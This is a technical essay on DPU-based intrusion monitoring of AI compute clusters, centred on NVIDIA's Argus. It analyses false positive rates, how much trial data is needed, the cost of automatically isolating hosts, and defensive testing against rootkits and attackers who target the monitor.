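A security team that uses both a host agent and a DPU has two sets of alerts to investigate, and most of those alerts will probably be false. Even very accurate monitors can produce mostly false alerts, because harmless activities in a cluster vastly outnumber those that involve an intruder. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a false positive rate for Argus, so operators have to measure it themselves, which takes more data than they might expect.

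### Why most alerts are false

Each time a monitor makes a check, such as comparing a new process with the baseline, it either raises an alert or does not. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless activities that do. The base rate is the share of all checks that concern an attack. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the measure that matters most to the analyst who investigates them.

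Precision follows from the other three. Suppose a monitor makes N judgements, with a base rate b, a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. Attacks account for b × N of the judgements and produce t × b × N true alerts. The other (1 − b) × N judgements are harmless and produce f × (1 − b) × N false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' rule:

```
precision = (t × b) / (t × b + f × (1 − b))
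```

When attacks are rare, their base rate b is small and 1 − b is close to 1, so precision is high only if the false-positive rate f is much smaller than t × b, where t is the true-positive rate.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson used this formula to argue that false alarms limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. In Axelsson's first example, a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

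Axelsson then considers a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of intrusions instead, precision would fall only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

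Analysts may ignore a monitor long before its precision gets that low. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills that most people no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. At the time, nobody had run similar experiments in computer security.

### A cluster of 10,000 hosts

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 hosts and the monitor classifies activity on each one 1,000 times a day, for a total of 10 million classifications. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. If intrusions trigger an average of 0.3 alerts a day, only about 0.3% of all alerts are true.

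| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 75% |

At ten minutes each, 100 false alarms take almost 17 hours to investigate, so the operator would need two full-time analysts every day to find one true alert about every three days. To hold false alarms to one a day, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 million, and even then more than three-quarters of its alerts would be false.

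The assumed rate of 0.3 true alerts a day is probably high for a well-protected cluster. One intrusion a month that sets off nine alerts would produce this rate. If intrusions produced just one true alert a year, and the monitor raised one false alarm a day, only about one in 366 alerts would be true. A good monitor can therefore have low precision because intrusions are rare.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is almost useless here because a monitor that never raised an alert would still be right about nearly all of the 10 million judgements each day.

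A false positive rate can also mislead, because it depends on what counts as one judgement. A monitor that checks 800 processes every second makes 69 million checks a day on one host. A vendor that counted each check could report a tiny rate for a monitor that raises a false alarm on every host every day. Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem and avoids it by treating ten log records as one unit. False alarms per host per day is a better measure for operators, because the number of checks doesn't affect it. The target of one false alarm a day across the cluster is equivalent to one per 10,000 host-days.

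Publishing raw counts also helps. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019), which describes a detector for safety-critical software, lists the number of false positives and judgements for each component. One component had no false positives in over a billion judgements, while another had two in 66, a problem that an overall percentage would have hidden.

### How much data a test needs

A short trial with no false alarms is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because even a poor monitor can go a week without raising one. The rule of three gives the amount of data needed. If the false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless judgements is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, an operator therefore needs about 30 million independent harmless judgements without a single alarm.

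The example cluster makes that many judgements in three days. A trial on 100 hosts would take 300 days.

The monitor also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A monitor whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10 million would average three false alarms during the trial and have only a 5% chance of raising none. A monitor ten times better would pass about 74% of the time. An operator can allow for one false alarm by planning a trial of about 47 million judgements, but should decide this in advance, because extending a trial until the results look good makes a bad monitor much more likely to pass.

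### Identical containers and bursts of alerts

Judgements in an AI cluster are often not independent. If a company runs 500 copies of one inference server, a rule that wrongly flags a library in one copy will probably flag it in all of them, so thirty million judgements of those copies mostly repeat a few tests. Repeated scans have the same weakness, because a process that was harmless at noon is very likely to be harmless a second later. NVIDIA presents the consistent behaviour of identical containers as an advantage for detection, and it is, but it also means that a long trial provides less evidence than the same number of independent judgements would.

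False alarms will therefore tend to arrive in bursts. A monitor that raises 500 false alarms in one morning and none for the next 499 days has the same daily average as one that raises a single false alarm every day, but the security team would experience the two very differently.

If most bursts of false alarms follow software updates, the number of updates is a better measure of a trial's size than the number of judgements. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 updates without a burst to show that fewer than 1 in 100 causes one. At two updates a week, that is almost three years. Few operators will wait that long, so most should plan for bursts even if their trial had none.

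Grouping alerts makes a burst much easier to handle. Argus's messages identify the container image, so the security team can treat 500 matching alerts as one case. But an intruder in one of those containers could then go unnoticed. An analyst should look for any container that differs from the others, for example by connecting to an address that no other container uses.

### The cost of isolating the wrong host

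A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time if the monitor only sends alerts. It can do far more harm if the DPU automatically cuts the host off from the network.

Suppose a training job uses 16,384 GPUs that have to run in sync. Isolating one of its hosts stops every GPU, and the job loses half an hour while it restarts and repeats the work since its last checkpoint. That wastes 8,192 GPU-hours, or about $25,000 to $33,000 at the A100 rental price given earlier.

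With eight GPUs per host, the job occupies 2,048 of the example cluster's 10,000 hosts, so it would receive about 20 of the 100 daily false alarms. If each one isolated a host, the job would lose roughly ten hours a day. At one false alarm a day across the cluster, it would lose half an hour about every five days, or 0.4% of its time. That is slightly more than the slowdown from Alibaba's profiler in the test described earlier. Automatic isolation on a large training job therefore needs a false positive rate of around 1 in 10 million just to keep the lost time close to the slowdown from an ordinary host tool.

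Isolating an inference host is much less disruptive. If other copies of the server can take over its requests, half an hour offline wastes only four GPU-hours. Automatic isolation makes more sense for inference hosts, especially because they hold complete weights. The main danger is that a burst of false alarms isolates all 500 copies at once and takes the service offline. Operators should limit how many hosts the system can isolate in an hour without a person's approval.

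*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless. In a cluster, waiting is safest where a limit on outgoing traffic would slow a theft.

Another option is to require a second piece of evidence before isolating a host. Suppose a check against the host agent's records confirms half of the true alerts but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. The 100 false alarms a day would fall to 0.1 and the 0.3 true alerts to 0.15, so 60% of confirmed alerts would be true. The other half of the true alerts would still go to an analyst. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both use the same out-of-date baseline, an update could trigger a false alarm in both.

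### Published accuracy figures

When NVIDIA launched Argus in April 2025, it said the product reports only real threats by "eliminating false positives", but gave no figure or test. No finite test could prove that claim, and Argus's own rules make it hard to believe. NVIDIA's November 2025 guide defines an alert as a sign of an immediate threat or impact that requires investigation or response. A routine checkpoint can trigger an alert, which is a false positive by that definition. An operator can turn off the rule that raises this alert, but the claim would then depend on the operator's settings.

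Liu and colleagues tested RDMI's detection more directly. They installed six rootkits, including two they had written themselves using known techniques, and RDMI detected all six. This is a small sample. A detector that caught only 61% of such rootkits would still catch six in a row one time in 20. Liu and colleagues report no false positive rate and say that improving detection accuracy was not their aim. Some of their queries, such as the process list, only collect data, so they have no false positive rate until someone writes a rule for what counts as suspicious.

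BlueGuard's abstract gives no error rate, and Albanna and colleagues say it focuses on performance and infrastructure. They have not published detection results for their own monitor either.

More figures exist for detectors that inspect network traffic, but their tests have problems too. In *ProtectNIC* (2024), Xu, Choudhury and colleagues describe a ransomware detector that they plan to run on a BlueField card. They report 99% accuracy and an F1 score above 0.93, but no false positive rate. Their test set had only about 3,100 harmless connections, so even zero false positives would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. If the scores were exactly 99% and 0.93, about 20 of those connections would have been false positives, a rate of roughly 0.6%. The planned system drops packets that it classifies as malicious, so false positives would interrupt real work.

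*Rethinking IPv6 Defense* (2026) reports 100% precision for a detector on a different company's network card in all 15 of its laboratory attack scenarios. This is encouraging, but precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. The same design missed more attacks on a software switch, probably because its timing was less regular there. This is a good reason to test a monitor on the hardware that will run it.

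| System | Test | Published result | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus (NVIDIA) | No published accuracy test | Claim of "eliminating false positives" | Not given |
| RDMI (Liu and colleagues) | Six rootkits | All detected | Not given |
| BlueGuard (Orenbach and colleagues) | Memory scans on a BlueField-2 | 4.3 times faster detection | Not given in the abstract |
| App Shield with Morpheus (NVIDIA) | One ransomware attack | Detected in under 12 seconds | Not given |
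| ProtectNIC (Xu and colleagues) | Recorded network traffic | 99% accuracy | Not given |
| FSNIC (O'Cuill and colleagues) | Two public traffic datasets, in simulation | 97.68% and 96.40% accuracy | 3% and 0.06% |
| IPv6 detector (*Rethinking IPv6 Defense*) | 15 laboratory attack scenarios | 100% precision | No false positives in the tests |

FSNIC's rates are the most useful in the table because O'Cuill and colleagues also report the number of false alarms: 94 on one dataset and two on the other. Dividing these counts by the rates gives about 3,100 harmless samples in each dataset. At the lower rate, 0.06%, a cluster with 10 million judgements a day would have more than 6,000 false alarms. Two false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate on similar traffic could be as high as 0.2%.

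None of these tests used real AI workloads to measure false alarms. No independent test of Argus's accuracy is widely known, so an operator has no good basis for predicting how many false alarms it will raise.

### Problems with intrusion datasets

FSNIC's two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, date from 2015 and 2017. They contain ordinary network traffic and no record of a host's memory, so they can't be used to test Argus's memory rules. Their traffic also has little in common with the traffic between thousands of GPUs exchanging partial results.

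Such datasets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a working cluster would encounter, because researchers need enough attacks to measure detection. The resulting precision is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on a working cluster. About half of the CICIDS2017 samples in O'Cuill and colleagues' test were attacks, and the detector's precision was 99.93%. If only one sample in 100,000 were an attack, the same detector would have a precision of about 1.4%.

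Combining data from different places can make detection look easier than it is. Xu and colleagues took ransomware traffic from one collection and harmless traffic from another, UNSW-NB15. A model trained on both could learn to tell the two networks apart instead of recognising ransomware. Their model counts four-byte pieces of each connection. IPv4 addresses are four bytes long, so the model may have learned some addresses if the data included packet headers.

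Unrealistic background activity is an older problem. Axelsson reviewed a large test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the American defence research agency, using simulated workstations and traffic. When the testers introduced new attacks, detection fell sharply, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same as in the training data. A detector can learn such traffic closely and still raise many alarms when a real user does something harmless but new.

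Another study in Axelsson's review used system calls recorded mostly on working systems. The researchers trained their detectors on part of the harmless data and measured false alarms on the rest. An operator could do the same with a cluster's records, ideally training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones so that the test includes some software changes.

Mistakes in the labels also limit what a dataset can measure. If one in 1,000 samples labelled harmless is really an attack, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is 10,000 times the target for the example cluster. To measure a rate as low as the target, someone has to investigate each alert instead of relying on the labels.

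### Drift after updates

A false positive rate describes one version of a monitor on one set of workloads. AI software changes quickly, and a new version of PyTorch may start different processes or load libraries that are missing from the baseline. Behaviour can also change without an update, for example when a longer training job produces larger checkpoints. *Rethinking IPv6 Defense* lists fixed thresholds as a limitation of its design, because traffic varies with the time of day and the workload.

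Kernel updates can cause a different kind of error. If Argus misread the kernel's records because its kernel map was out of date, it could raise a burst of false alarms for every host running that kernel.

A long trial can also end up measuring a version of the monitor that its vendor has already replaced. According to the dates on NVIDIA's download page, a 300-day trial that began with the first release of Argus would have ended on June 30, 2026, almost six months after the second version came out.

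Identical containers make it easier to trace the cause of alerts. An operator can run the old version of Argus on 50 inference hosts and the new version on another 50, with the same image and similar traffic. If alerts come only from the second group, the new version is the likely cause. The same comparison works for a new container image or kernel if the operator changes only one thing at a time.

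Operators usually respond to false alarms by adding exceptions, which can gradually make a monitor less useful. Axelsson notes that making a rule more specific can reduce both false alarms and detection. In the extreme case, an operator who turned off all 14 of Argus's alerts would have a false positive rate of zero. The operator therefore needs to measure false alarms and detection with the same settings.

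### A sound test on real AI workloads

A reasonable test would cover 1,000 hosts for 30 days, or 30,000 host-days. At 1,000 judgements per host per day, this produces the 30 million judgements needed to test the target of one false alarm per 10,000 host-days. Because the judgements aren't independent, the operator should choose hosts with as many different images, kernels and types of job as possible. Testing 1,000 copies of a single inference server would be easy, but the operator would learn very little about false alarms on the rest of the cluster.

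The workloads should include large training jobs, inference under heavy and light load, data preparation and ad hoc research work. The month of testing should also include failed hosts, restarted jobs, engineers debugging in production, and software updates, including at least one kernel update, because these are likely to cause many of the false alarms. The operator should schedule any of these events that don't happen on their own.

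Before the 30-day test, the operator can spend a few weeks adjusting the rules and adding exceptions. The settings should then stay fixed until the test ends. If the operator keeps adding exceptions during the test, it will measure how well it can explain past alarms rather than how many alarms to expect next month.

The best evidence of whether an alert is false is outside the monitor, in login records, the scheduler's job history and notes of planned maintenance. Two analysts should review each alert separately and count it as unresolved if they can't explain it. Calling every unexplained alert harmless would raise the measured false positive rate and might hide a real intruder.

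The operator should also run harmless imitations of attacks at random times, such as a reverse shell to a machine it owns. Otherwise, a monitor that had stopped working would get a perfect score, because it would raise no false alarms. Alerts about these imitations are correct, so the operator should count them separately. It should also leave out any period when a host went unmonitored, because a broken monitor would otherwise add days without alerts to the total.

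For rules that might block traffic or isolate hosts, the monitor should only record what it would have done. The operator can then use the scheduler's records to work out how much computing time each false alarm would have wasted. Mistakenly isolating an idle host would have wasted almost none, while isolating a host in a 16,384-GPU job would have wasted 8,192 GPU-hours. Automatic isolation may therefore be acceptable on some hosts and not on others, even with the same false positive rate.

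The results should list the raw number of false alarms for each rule, image and type of workload, along with the host-days, software versions and settings. They should also give the largest number of alerts in any one hour, since an average hides bursts. A vendor could run the test, but results from an independent laboratory or a group of operators would be more convincing, particularly if they included the rules that performed badly.

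## Testing against attackers who target the monitor

A monitor with few false alarms can still miss an intruder who knows how it works. DPU-based monitoring assumes that its rules cover the attack, that traces stay in memory long enough to read, that the kernel's records are accurate and that the card itself is secure. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions on systems that work much like a DPU, but have published much less about the other two.

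### Six known rootkits

RDMI detected all six of the rootkits that Liu and colleagues ran against its 11 policies.

| Rootkit | What it changes in the kernel | Policies that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Adore-ng | Functions that list files and network connections; a process's privileges | 3 |
| Sutekh | Table of system calls; a process's privileges | 2 |
| Diamorphine | Table of system calls; a process's privileges | 2 |
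| Spy | Programs notified of keystrokes | 1 |
| Terminal rootkit, written for the test | Function that receives terminal input | 1 |
| Network rootkit, written for the test | Functions that filter packets | 1 |

RDMI's perfect score depended on having the right policies, since only one of them detected Spy. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started with no policies on a server that already had the rootkits installed, then added policies one at a time. Each new policy detected the rootkits it was meant for. Adding policies this quickly is useful, but someone has to know about an attack before writing a policy for it.

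The two rootkits written for the test are the weakest evidence, because they use techniques from the same earlier publications that Liu and colleagues cite for the matching policies. The test therefore shows that RDMI can find the right records on a working server and apply its rules correctly, but not how often it would detect a rootkit that RDMI's designers had never studied.

The policy that checks each process's user and group gave more encouraging results. It detected three of the rootkits because all three gave a process administrator rights. Rules based on what intruders want, such as administrator rights, are likely to stay useful for longer than rules based on how one rootkit works.

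A better test would use attacks that other people wrote after the designers had finalized the monitor's rules. The monitor would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches more than 90% of such attacks, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Small variations on one rootkit shouldn't count as separate attacks.

Liu and colleagues' test of RDMI also assumed that the server starts in a known good state and that an attacker compromises the kernel only afterwards. Operators who rely on the same assumption need to verify the host's startup as well as the card's.

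### Changes that last a few milliseconds

An intruder's change to memory may be gone before the monitor next reads that location. If the change lasts for a time d, the scan interval is T and the timing is random, the chance of seeing the change is:

```
P = min(1, d / T)
```

If the monitor reads the record every 100 milliseconds, it has a 10% chance of catching a change that lasts 10 milliseconds. If the change happens 20 times independently, the monitor has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of catching it at least once.

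| Scan interval | Chance of seeing one 10 ms change | Chance of seeing at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1% | 18% |
| 100 ms | 10% | 88% |
| 50 ms | 20% | 99% |
| 10 ms | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues tested RDMI against a rootkit that repeatedly changed the credentials of chosen processes and then restored them. At 200 changes a second, RDMI detected all of them, while a version that ran the searches in software on another server detected 57%. LibVMI detected only about 20% once the rate passed 50 a second. At much higher rates, RDMI also began to miss changes.

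The formula fits these results well. RDMI's query for the user and group of every process takes 4.477 milliseconds. At 200 changes a second, changes come five milliseconds apart, so RDMI has time for a full reading per change. The software version takes about twice as long, roughly nine milliseconds. If each change lasts until the next one, the formula gives 5 ÷ 9, or 56%.

An AI host may have many more processes than the test server. With ten times as many, the same query would take about 45 milliseconds and the capture rate would fall to roughly 11%. A DPU that read these records once a second would catch about 0.5%. These low capture rates matter only against a careful intruder, because many intrusions leave traces for much longer.

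A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only after two successive readings break the monitor's rules, but this makes short changes harder to detect. If readings are 100 milliseconds apart, a 10-millisecond change can appear in at most one of them, so it won't trigger an alert. The monitor could instead repeat a mismatched reading immediately and count the mismatches that disappear. One is probably harmless, but 20 in an hour involving the same process would deserve an analyst's attention.

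### Random scans and event triggers

The formula also assumes that the intruder can't predict the scans. In *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap*, a survey of memory introspection, Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014) warn that this may be false. Reading a lot of memory can disturb the timing of the host's own memory accesses, which might reveal when scans happen. If the scans are also regular, the chance of detection could be far below d ÷ T.

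Random waits between scans stop an intruder who knows how scans are timed from evading them more often than one who doesn't, provided the waits have no guaranteed minimum. An exponential distribution works well because the chance of a scan in the next millisecond is always the same, however long ago the last one was. With an average wait of T, the chance of catching a change that lasts for time d is 1 − e^(−d/T). For a 10-millisecond change and an average wait of 100 milliseconds, that is 9.5%. Regular scans every 100 milliseconds would catch 10% of such changes if the changes were randomly timed, so random waits don't improve the average result.

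Argus has a setting for the delay between scans, but NVIDIA's guide lists no option to randomise it. Such an option should be easy to add.

More frequent scans help too, but they put more load on the host. Jain and colleagues cite a system that took 50 milliseconds per scan and could keep its overhead at 1% by scanning every five seconds. At that interval, the chance of catching a single change that lasts 10 milliseconds is 0.2%.

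An event-triggered monitor avoids most of this trade-off by reacting when something writes to an important memory location. *KI-Mon ARM* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of KI-Mon that watches the connection between an Arm processor and its memory. The monitor's hardware filters out writes to addresses outside the chosen ranges, then writes of approved values, and sends the addresses and values of the remaining writes to its software.

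For a pointer that should always lead to a known kernel function, any unapproved value counts as an attack. A list of kernel modules needs a more complex check because modules are also added and removed legitimately. When a module appears, KI-Mon hashes its code and waits 30 milliseconds. If the module is no longer on the list, KI-Mon checks whether the module's code is still mapped in memory and whether the hash still matches. A match means someone has hidden the module instead of removing it. The check takes about 15 milliseconds of the monitor's processor time, excluding the wait.

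Lee and colleagues tested one rule of each type against techniques from two real rootkits, and both rules worked. Their prototype needs custom hardware and a modified kernel, and can watch up to 16 address ranges. It can also miss a value that the processor overwrites and then restores, because both writes might stay in the processor's cache and never reach memory. Lee and colleagues solve this by keeping important records in a region where every write reaches memory immediately, but reading from that region is significantly slower.

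A DPU connects to the host through PCI Express, so it can't watch the processor's writes in this way. But it does see the packets passing through the card, which the host can't hide from it. If the first packet of an unfamiliar outbound connection made the DPU read the host's memory immediately, the DPU could often identify the program responsible before it exited. A shell that stayed open for only 200 milliseconds would be much easier to catch this way than with a scan every second. NVIDIA's guide doesn't describe such a trigger in Argus.

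### Checking the kernel's records

A compromised kernel can mislead a monitor outside the host, because the monitor uses the kernel's own records to interpret what it reads. Jain and colleagues divide the semantic gap into a "weak" problem, building tools that can interpret memory, and a "strong" problem, interpreting memory correctly when the operating system is hostile. In 2014 they considered only the weak problem solved. RDMI and KI-Mon don't solve the strong problem, since both need the kernel to be clean when they start.

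One defence is to verify the address mappings. The monitor finds the page tables the processor is actually using, translates the addresses of important kernel records, and checks that the results match the locations it recorded at a clean startup. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that KI-Mon is vulnerable to altered mappings. A DPU could translate and compare the addresses, but it needs help to find the page tables because it can't read the processor's registers.

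That help could come from a hypervisor or from firmware. Jain and colleagues describe HyperCheck, which used a special processor mode to add the missing register value to its copies of memory. The firmware has to work quickly, because Linux and Windows hang if the processor spends too long in that mode. The firmware would also add to the code the operator has to trust.

Cross-checks between records, such as the comparison of the process list with the ID table described earlier, need no such help. But the intruder may find a record that nobody thought to compare. The Linux kernel has hundreds of types of record, and Jain and colleagues doubt that automated analysis can cover every hiding place.

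They also give an example that a single copy of memory can't settle. A malicious kernel module could send packets without creating the connection record that normally goes with them, so the kernel's list of connections would look complete. Unlike a monitor that reads only memory, a DPU can compare that list with the traffic on the card. A connection that carries packets but is missing from the list would be good evidence of tampering, once the operator had excluded RDMA and traffic from virtual machines, which have their own kernels.

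The remaining defence is to prevent changes to the kernel. A hypervisor can ensure that no page of kernel memory is both writable and executable, and can allow only approved modules to load. HookSafe, another system in the survey, moves function pointers into memory that the kernel can't change. These defences make a monitor's readings more reliable, but they depend on an administrator correctly judging which modules are safe.

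Hosts without a hypervisor have to rely on signed modules and the kernel's own restrictions, which an intruder may be able to turn off after taking over the kernel. A DPU can't stop an intruder from changing the kernel's code, but it can look for changes by hashing that code. Reading the 12.6 megabytes of code in RDMI's example would take about 0.4 milliseconds at 32 gigabytes per second. Linux changes small parts of its own code for tracing and speed, so the monitor would need to recognise those changes to avoid false alarms.

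### Flaws in the card

Even accurate readings are useless if an intruder controls the DPU. Published security notices describe flaws in BlueField's management functions and in the interfaces that carry commands and network traffic.

heise's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* identifies CVE-2025-23256 as the most dangerous flaw in a group that NVIDIA fixed in September 2025, and reports no known attacks at the time. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) describes it as an authorisation error that let a local attacker change the card's configuration. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers another management flaw, which an attacker with high privileges could use to run code.

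The flaws from July 2026 are more serious. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes one that a user could exploit through a virtual function, a share of the network card that a host can give to a virtual machine. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an attacker needs only low privileges. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports a second flaw in the card's virtio-net component, which presents the card to the host as a standard virtual network device.

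| Disclosed | Affected part | Possible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Management interface | Changed configuration | High |
| October 2025 | Management interface | Attacker's code runs | 6.7 out of 10 |
| July 2026 | Command interface | Attacker's code runs on the card | 9.0 out of 10 |
| July 2026 | Virtio-net on BlueField-3 | Data written to unintended memory; attacker's code runs | 9.0 out of 10 |

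The command-interface flaw is the most worrying for monitoring because an attack can start from the host, which the card is supposed to watch. Zero Trust mode closes several management routes from the host, but the host still needs a way to use the network. An operator can reduce the risk by giving virtual functions only to workloads that need them.

Patching is the main remedy, but fixes can take months to arrive through a server's manufacturer. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) is dated February 26, almost six months after the September 2025 disclosures, and *DSA-2026-121* (2026) followed on March 3, more than four months after the October flaw became public. Dell covers other NVIDIA network cards in these notices but sends owners of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 to NVIDIA for updates. An operator who relies only on Dell's updates could leave the DPUs unpatched.

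AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the patches in a later NVIDIA bulletin to July 28, 2026. NVIDIA provides security fixes for long-term versions of its firmware for up to three years, which helps operators who don't want new features with every patch. After an update, operators can use attestation to confirm that each card loaded the fixed firmware.

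### When the monitor goes silent

Unless someone checks, a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. Argus can report that it has failed to start or gone offline because of an internal error, but a card that has lost power or been taken over by an intruder may send nothing.

Another machine therefore has to check for regular reports and raise an alarm when they stop. NVIDIA's *WaitingForNetworkConfig and DPU health* describes a similar check already used for network settings. After a host's configuration changes, a controller waits for the DPU to confirm that it has applied the settings and that its services are healthy. A version for monitoring would also have to cover Argus and keep running when no settings have changed.

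If each card reports every 10 seconds, an alarm after three missed reports takes about 30 seconds. Sending a terabyte at 100 gigabits a second takes 80 seconds, so the alarm would come before the transfer finished but leave a person little time to act. The switch could automatically limit outgoing traffic from any host whose card is silent. In a cluster of 10,000 hosts, restarting each card once a month would cause about 333 silences a day, so the alarm system also needs the maintenance schedule.

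Regular reports show only that something is still sending them, and an intruder who controls the card could send them too. A stronger check is to start a harmless process with a random name on the host at an unpredictable time and check that Argus reports it. This tests the memory reading, the rules and the forwarding together. If the report doesn't arrive, any of them could have failed, and an intruder is only one possible cause.

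### Testing whether Argus is "invisible"

When NVIDIA launched Argus, it said that Argus "remains invisible to attackers" even if they have compromised the system, and NVIDIA repeats the claim on its product page. This is true in the narrow sense that Argus has no program or file on the host for an intruder to find.

The claim is doubtful in a broader sense. NVIDIA's deployment instructions require a particular IOMMU setting in the host's boot options, and the host can normally identify its network card's model. Neither proves that Argus is running, since many hosts have the same card and setting for other reasons. But RDMI's memory reads slowed some programs by a few percent, and Jain and colleagues' warning about timing applies to any monitor that reads a lot of memory.

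A blind test could show whether an intruder can detect Argus. Testers would get full control of 40 identical hosts, with Argus running on a random half, and try to identify which hosts were running it. If Argus is invisible, they can only guess, and guessing gives 26 or more correct answers only about 4% of the time. A score that high would therefore be fairly strong evidence that Argus can be detected. No such test appears to have been published. Whatever the result, operators should assume that an intruder has read NVIDIA's public guides and expects to find a monitor.

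### An independent adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the testers know how the monitor works and can change their approach after each result. This imitates a skilled intruder much better than running a fixed collection of old rootkits. The testers should be independent of the vendor and have the monitor's documentation, its rules and a copy to practise on. They also need a laboratory cluster that runs real training and inference jobs, because the number of processes affects the scan interval.

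| Assumption | Test | Measure | Repair if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the attack | New attacks by people who did not write the rules | Share detected, and time to detection | New rules, then a different set of attacks |
| Changes last long enough | Harmless changes of known length at random times | Capture rate for each length | Shorter or random waits; event triggers |
| The kernel's records are accurate | Comparison with a trusted reference on the test host | Share of false records that the monitor reports | Mapping checks; cross-checks; enforced kernel integrity |
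| The card resists the host | Malformed data sent to the card's interfaces and to Argus in a laboratory | Crashes and unauthorised access | Patches; fewer interfaces open to the host |
| Someone notices a failure | Monitors and forwarding programs shut down without warning | Time until a person responds | Regular reports; random test processes |

The software version and settings should stay the same throughout each round, as in a test for false alarms. After a round, the vendor can fix what failed, but the testers should then look for new weaknesses as well as repeat the old attacks.

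The report should also state what access the testers started with, because an intruder with administrator rights on a host tests different defences from a tenant with one virtual function or someone with access to the management network. It should give separate results for each, including how much data the testers could have stolen before detection and how many attempts failed. Details that would help attackers can go to the vendor first, and the public version can describe the type of weakness and the repair.

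No independent adaptive test of Argus or any other DPU-based monitor is widely known. The closest published work is RDMI's capture-rate experiment, but RDMI's designers ran it, used one kind of change and varied only the speed. The GOODKIT team repeated the experiment, which at least makes GOODKIT and RDMI easier to compare.

Without waiting for the full test, an operator can try harmless timed changes and unannounced shutdowns on a few spare hosts. These require no malware and would show whether the scan interval and alarms work as intended on the operator's own cluster.
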